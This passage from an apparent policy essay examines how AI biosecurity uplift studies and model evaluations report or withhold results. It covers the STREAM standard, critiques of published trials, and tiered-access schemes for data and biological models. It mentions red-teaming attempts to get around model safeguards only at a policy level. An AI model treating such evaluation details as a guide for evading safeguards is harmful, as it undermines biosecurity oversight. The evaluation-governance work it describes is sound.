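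Expert 2, who works in government, said that someone who discovers a vulnerability while working on a government contract has a classification guide to follow, and that officials can pass the discovery to people able to act on it. Academics have no equivalent, so a university team whose participants get something alarming from a chatbot must work out for itself whom to tell, and may find a journalist easier to reach than the right official. Expert 4 had no disciplined method and was unsure how hard malicious people try. This expert thought that if they don't try very hard, much of the concern about dual-use research is overblown.

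### Does secrecy damage the evidence?

Readers can partly check the complaints of Experts 3 and 7 against the published studies. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed four early ones, including the MIT class exercise, and found the methods immature and often poorly described. The research organization RAND, in a trial with 45 participants, and OpenAI, in one with 100, compared AI with the internet, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but Peppin and colleagues could not find how many people took part, what expertise they had or whether the result was statistically significant.

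Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now out of date, and several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, a company that sells AI models. Their criticism of the reporting is more convincing. They also noticed that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies. This isn't evidence that the contractor did anything wrong, but if one firm helps design most of the tests and the tests stay private, outsiders can't find a mistake they all share.

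Some of the weaknesses in these studies don't come from secrecy. Small samples, for example, are usually due to limited funding. Fear of helping attackers often can't explain omissions either, since nobody could misuse the number of participants in a trial. The RAND report is a harder case because it did not name the models it tested. Naming a model that had proved helpful might send attackers to it, but without the name, readers can't tell which products the result applies to or when it has gone out of date.

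In its 2025 model card for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta mentioned a trial of uplift among novices but gave no results or numbers. Outside researchers had an unusually strong interest in the result because the model is open-weight. Meta could have reported the size of the groups and their average scores in one sentence without revealing any method of attack.

Selective secrecy can also mislead people. The public record would look reassuring if companies published only trials in which AI made no difference, and frightening if researchers published only alarming results because those seemed worth the risk of disclosure, regardless of the truth. Readers can learn from the contrast between the laboratory trial and the computer-based tests only because both teams published.

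### What the STREAM standard allows researchers to withhold

The usual reply is that researchers can report evidence without the dangerous content. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed attempt to say how, lists 28 things a developer should report about a chemical or biological test. The team that wrote it, which included staff of SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and removed or changed items that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. For the remaining items, the standard does not penalize a developer for leaving out sensitive details if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen those details and attests to what they show. The developer must confirm in the report that it has shared them.

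| Part of the evaluation | What the developer may leave out | What it must still report |
|---|---|---|
| Example question and answer | Major parts, such as the name of a pathogen | Enough to show how complex the task is |
| Instructions for an automated grader | Sensitive details in the example prompt | How the grader judged the answers |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | Details that could help attackers, if a third party has them | Whether testers made any attempts |
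| Ways of getting the model's best performance | Sensitive details, with an independent attestation | A list of the methods used |
| Disagreements about the level of risk | Sensitive information | Whether there were notable disagreements |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of a redacted question. The example blacks out the pathogen and the subject of the question, and replaces about a thousand words of the answer with short notes on what is missing. Readers can still see that the question requires a long, detailed procedure and is of about average difficulty for the test. This lets them judge whether the test is demanding, but not whether the answer is correct. They have to rely on the independent party to check the answer, and on its having the expertise and time to do so properly.

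Even in the standard's example report, the fictional developer lists tests of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence but can't describe them because of information hazards. A panel of government experts confirms the overall conclusion. This is better than the company's word alone, but it doesn't resolve Expert 7's complaint, since readers still have to trust a small group whose reasoning they can't examine.

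The standard is also less useful for uplift studies than for other tests. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are sets of questions put to a model, and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people. Under that guidance, researchers should describe how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, which models they used and whether safeguards were on. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, but deciding what to disclose about the task itself is harder. Researchers should disclose as much as is "feasible and advisable" given the information hazards, and two careful teams could follow that wording and make opposite decisions.

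Developers had not consistently done even the easier parts. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the standard, which they had all helped write, with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave an example question. Anthropic had used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it required a model to recall facts or to plan. Reed and colleagues thought developers might have left out examples for fear of revealing something dangerous, and recommended redacting the most sensitive parts of an example, as OpenAI had done in 2024. They suspected that some other omissions might have had commercial reasons.

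They also found a case in which the missing explanation was harmless. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format in its report but had not warned readers that an easier test can hide an improvement.

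## Who should be allowed to see what is withheld?

The STREAM standard lets a developer leave a dangerous detail out of its report if an independent party has seen it, but leaves open who else should see such material and who should choose them. Biosecurity experts have proposed several ways to restrict access, but most apply to biological data or AI models, and few apply to the transcripts and answer keys of uplift studies. Someone could support restricting access to a pathogen dataset and still want every transcript published.

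### Study results and materials

Before he wrote about AI, Jonas Sandbrink worked on how biologists should share risky results. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, noted that scientists increasingly post their data, code and detailed methods separately from the paper, so each part can have its own access rules. A journal could publish the paper while a repository holds the dangerous part and checks who is asking for it. Peer reviewers would get access while they judged the paper. A public entry describing the restricted file would let other scientists find and cite it, so its creators would still get credit.

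Medical research already controls access to sensitive data. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds patient records from British general practices, screens applicants and reviews their research plans. Other systems let researchers run code on records without seeing them. For data that nobody outside the team can have, Smith and Sandbrink suggested sharing a redacted or simulated version, or publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the file. The checksum reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later gets access to the file can use it to confirm that the file hasn't been altered.

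Smith and Sandbrink's approach would suit uplift studies well, though they were not writing about such studies. A team could publish its scores, put the transcripts and answer key in a repository, and let reviewers read everything. That would have helped with the MIT hackathon, where Esvelt alone decided who could see more of the chat logs. A published checksum would also have let an auditor confirm that the hidden checklist was the one the team had used for grading.

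Smith and Sandbrink also worried that researchers with fabricated or badly documented data might abuse such a system by inventing a security concern to avoid scrutiny, so someone has to verify whatever is withheld. This would add to the work of reviewers and editors, and Smith and Sandbrink suggested that funders pay for experts to do it. Another concern was that repositories would judge applicants by their institution's track record, which would shut out capable scientists at less established institutions.

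Smith and Sandbrink thought the best time to review a risky study was before it began. Journals have sometimes caught problems at publication, as with the botulinum toxin sequence, but researchers can now post a preprint without a journal. Smith and Sandbrink checked the policies of three large preprint servers. Two said they screened for biosecurity risks or dual-use research, but arXiv's description of its moderation didn't mention safety or security. Esvelt's group later posted both of its 2023 papers on arXiv.

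One form of early review is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the methods before the work starts and promises to publish whatever the results show. Smith and Sandbrink proposed adding a biosecurity expert to the review, who could recommend safer methods or advise against doing the study. They acknowledged that the format suits research that tests a hypothesis, whereas risky biology is often exploratory. Most uplift trials do test a hypothesis, so they would fit the format better than much of that biology. The promise to publish would also reduce the selective reporting that makes the public record on uplift hard to trust. Smith and Sandbrink left open whether the expert's review should be public, since explaining why a study is dangerous may show readers how to misuse it.

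The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security addressed the confidentiality of test results in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was drafting guidance for AI developers. Its first set of comments, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), drew on a distinction made by the research organization GovAI. Red-teaming a chatbot usually tests whether it gives non-experts information that experts already have, whereas red-teaming a biological AI model may produce dangerous information that nobody had before. The Center therefore wanted developers who red-team biological models to meet cybersecurity requirements and to have a publication policy for details that could threaten national security.

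NIST wrote in its second draft that some information might be better shared with a limited group of organizations, including government and outside evaluators. The Center's next comments, which also applied to chatbots, were *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In them, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) agreed with NIST and asked it to add that cybersecurity standards should protect the information and any platform for sharing it. They argued that a collection of highly sensitive results is an attractive target for hostile states and groups. They didn't say who should choose the organizations or what an evaluator could tell the public afterward.

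Hanke and colleagues also wanted NIST to more strongly discourage developers from running tests that closely match the production of dangerous pathogens, partly because such tests create "misuse roadmaps and protocols". But they weren't against uplift studies, and suggested that these include groups of participants who use versions of a model with different levels of safeguards, to measure how well the safeguards work.

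SecureBio gave NIST similar advice about how to run tests, but none about who should see the results. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, wrote that evaluations of dangerous capabilities might need secure environments, or proxy tests where those weren't possible. They also suggested that agencies host certain models and verify the identity of anyone who wants to use them, which would restrict access to the models but not to red-team reports.

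### Sharing the DNA screening data

The closest working example of tiered access to a hazardous study comes from DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers request, and in a 2025 *Science* study, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI design tools could help harmful sequences get past some of this screening. The team judged that some of its own data and tools could help people evade screening. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that Microsoft, working with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), then announced tiered access to that data and those tools.

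Carter and Butchello also describe an unnamed small international organization that had data and a tool from what appears to be the same study or a very similar one. It was considering checking each applicant's identity, link to the life sciences and stated reason for wanting the material. Users would also sign an agreement that depended on which files they requested. The organization had already spent staff time on the plan and expected to spend more on every applicant, and possibly to pay legal fees. It wanted guidance on how strict the checks should be for each level of risk, and standard agreements it could copy. A university team with hazardous transcripts would probably have the same difficulties.

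At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked with Microsoft on the project, described the review of an early report of the results. Reviewers disagreed widely about what was dangerous, and their opinions reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence because authors tend to keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Diggans concluded that the field needed "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard and a shared vocabulary for discussing it.

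His experience is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because too much stays hidden when any one reviewer can block a passage. Ten independent reviewers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting would together block a harmless passage about 65% of the time. Agreed norms would help by giving authors grounds to overrule an objection.

It's unclear how far experts could agree on such norms. At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes biological AI models, said that his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and set aside hypothetical ones. They may have agreed because this left out the questions on which experts differ most. Diggans also pointed out that researchers can't settle these disputes by experiment, since they can't make the proteins and see whether they would work as weapons.

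Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted openness to be the default and controlled access to require a very specific reason. He expected restrictions at publication to have limited effect, because some developers post their work online instead of submitting it to journals. Like Smith and Sandbrink, he wanted researchers to think about the risks much earlier and, in some cases, decide not to do the research.

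### Biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposed restricting access to a narrow set of the pathogen data that developers use to train biological AI models. Tom Inglesby, Anita Cicero and Jaspreet Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center co-wrote it. Pannu said the concern wasn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), so the proposal has little bearing on who should read the transcripts of a chatbot study.

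A companion paper by an overlapping group, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- **Level 0** covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- **Level 1** covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Providers would manage access and keep logs.
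- **Level 2** covers certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect. Providers would also confirm each user's identity.
- **Level 3** covers traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans. Users would need approval for what they planned to do.
- **Level 4** covers changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known natural forms. Users would have to pass screening first.

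At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can analyze data but not take a copy away. They would run their code there and could take out only results that had passed a check.

The argument for controlling data is that a model's abilities depend on what it learned from. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. But leaving data out achieves less if other people can get it and train the model further. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to restrict the most sensitive data before any developer has it, which they think could make it safer to release some models openly.

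They call the levels preliminary. The scheme assumes that data linking a virus's genes to its behavior are especially important, yet some models can already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models keep improving at this, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data. The rules would also cover only new data, so anything already public would stay public.

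In the companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Much of the proposal responds to the failings of earlier systems. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, for example, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

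Deadlines of this kind may still be too long in an outbreak. The *Science* article recommends letting expert panels lift restrictions during one, and the companion paper would remove them for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the framework but points out how hard this exception would have been to use in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Vaccine developers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and it might not have met by then.

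The objection is strong. Under the companion paper's definitions, even a plain genome sequence from a new human virus would be at Level 1. One solution would be to lift restrictions automatically when doctors report a new human infection, and let the panel restore them later. But nobody could take back the data scientists had shared in the meantime, which might include the kind the framework is most meant to protect.

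### AI models

Sandbrink's advice on access to models changed during 2023. In the June version of his paper on AI and biological misuse, he wrote that the key to reducing the biosecurity risks of language models was not to release them openly. He favored structured access, in which people use a model through a website or other interface controlled by its developer. He thought waiting for more evidence was "not a viable strategy", since a developer can't take back a model once its weights are public. Scientists with a good reason to ask about dangerous subjects could prove their identity and show that their work had passed a safety review. He conceded that open alternatives were often only a few months behind the best models, which limits what any one company can achieve by keeping its model closed.

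The December version is more cautious about restriction. Sandbrink still warned that people can remove the safeguards from an open model, but he added that open release makes further progress easiest and sometimes helps researchers understand the risks. He wanted developers and policymakers to gather evidence on when the risks outweigh these benefits. He also warned that giving only some people access to powerful AI could worsen inequality, and called for wider discussion of whether users should have to identify themselves. On this view, uplift studies matter more because their results would inform decisions about whether to release a model openly.

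The two versions also differ on study materials. In June, Sandbrink wrote that the details of biosecurity evaluations "should likely not be public", because people could use them to get around the tests. This reason for secrecy would apply even to questions that could not help an attacker. The December version drops this advice and calls for independent outside audits.

In January 2026, NTI|bio, the biosecurity program of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, published a more detailed proposal for managed access to biological AI models. The report, by Carter and Butchello, draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. It sorts models into four levels of risk. At Level 1, anyone can download the whole model. At Level 2, users must show who they are and that they belong to a relevant institution or group. At Level 3, they also need a reason to use the model,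 and at Level 4, they need a specific project that requires it.

If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and offers it only through an online interface, the requirements for access drop by one level. For example, a person must have a specific project to download a Level 4 model, but only a good reason to use it online. Carter and Butchello argue that this can widen access as well as reduce risk, since many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a large model themselves. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests and keep its safeguards in place.

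How well that monitoring would work is uncertain. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filtering requests or model outputs is poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. They propose three tiers of checks on users, modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. If they are right, the NTI|bio scheme's checks on people matter much more than its checks on requests.

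Scientists' career concerns may be a bigger obstacle to managed access. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees writes that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software. The academic expects that most committees won't give the same credit for a model released under managed access. Many university laboratories also can't afford to host a model for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing, which would help with the cost but not with promotion. They found that most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools, so a developer who restricts access may have fewer places to publish.

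### Who decides, and who can check?

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides on access | Who must pass a check | How outsiders could verify a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Sandbrink | Data, code and methods from risky studies | The repository, under rules that reflect the risk | Applicants and, in the medical model, their research plans | Peer reviewers see the material, and approved researchers can reuse it |
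| Unnamed organization in Carter and Butchello | Data and a tool from a DNA screening study | The organization itself | Every user of restricted files | Approved users can examine the files |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New pathogen data used to train AI | Data providers, under rules set by a national board | Users and, at higher levels, their projects | Approved users can run their own analysis in a secure system |
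| Carter and Butchello | Biological AI models | The developer or a hosting platform | Users and, at the highest level, their projects | Approved users can test the model, and peer review can justify fuller access |

The schemes differ most in who can refuse access. A developer that decides who may examine its own model has a reason to turn away critics, and so does a research team that controls access to its own transcripts. Bloomfield and colleagues come closest to solving this, with an independent board and a right of appeal. They mainly worried that scientists and funders would be too lenient about their own research, but an appeal would also help an outsider refused for a bad reason. Carter and Butchello ask platforms for transparent and consistent criteria, which would at least make unfair refusals easier to spot.

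Approved outsiders could verify results under any of these schemes, though a secure system allows a better test than privately reading a file. In a trusted research environment, a skeptic could reanalyze the data and publish the conclusions once they had passed a check. For an uplift study, a critic could similarly regrade the transcripts and publish new scores without removing the transcripts from the system. Such a system would be expensive for a single study, so a shared facility would make more sense. It might also give academics some of the official channel that Expert 2 said they lack.

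All these schemes would exclude some people with good reasons to see the withheld information. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, since the usual signs of legitimacy favor scientists at rich, established institutions over those in poorer countries. Some also warned that foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. Another said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.
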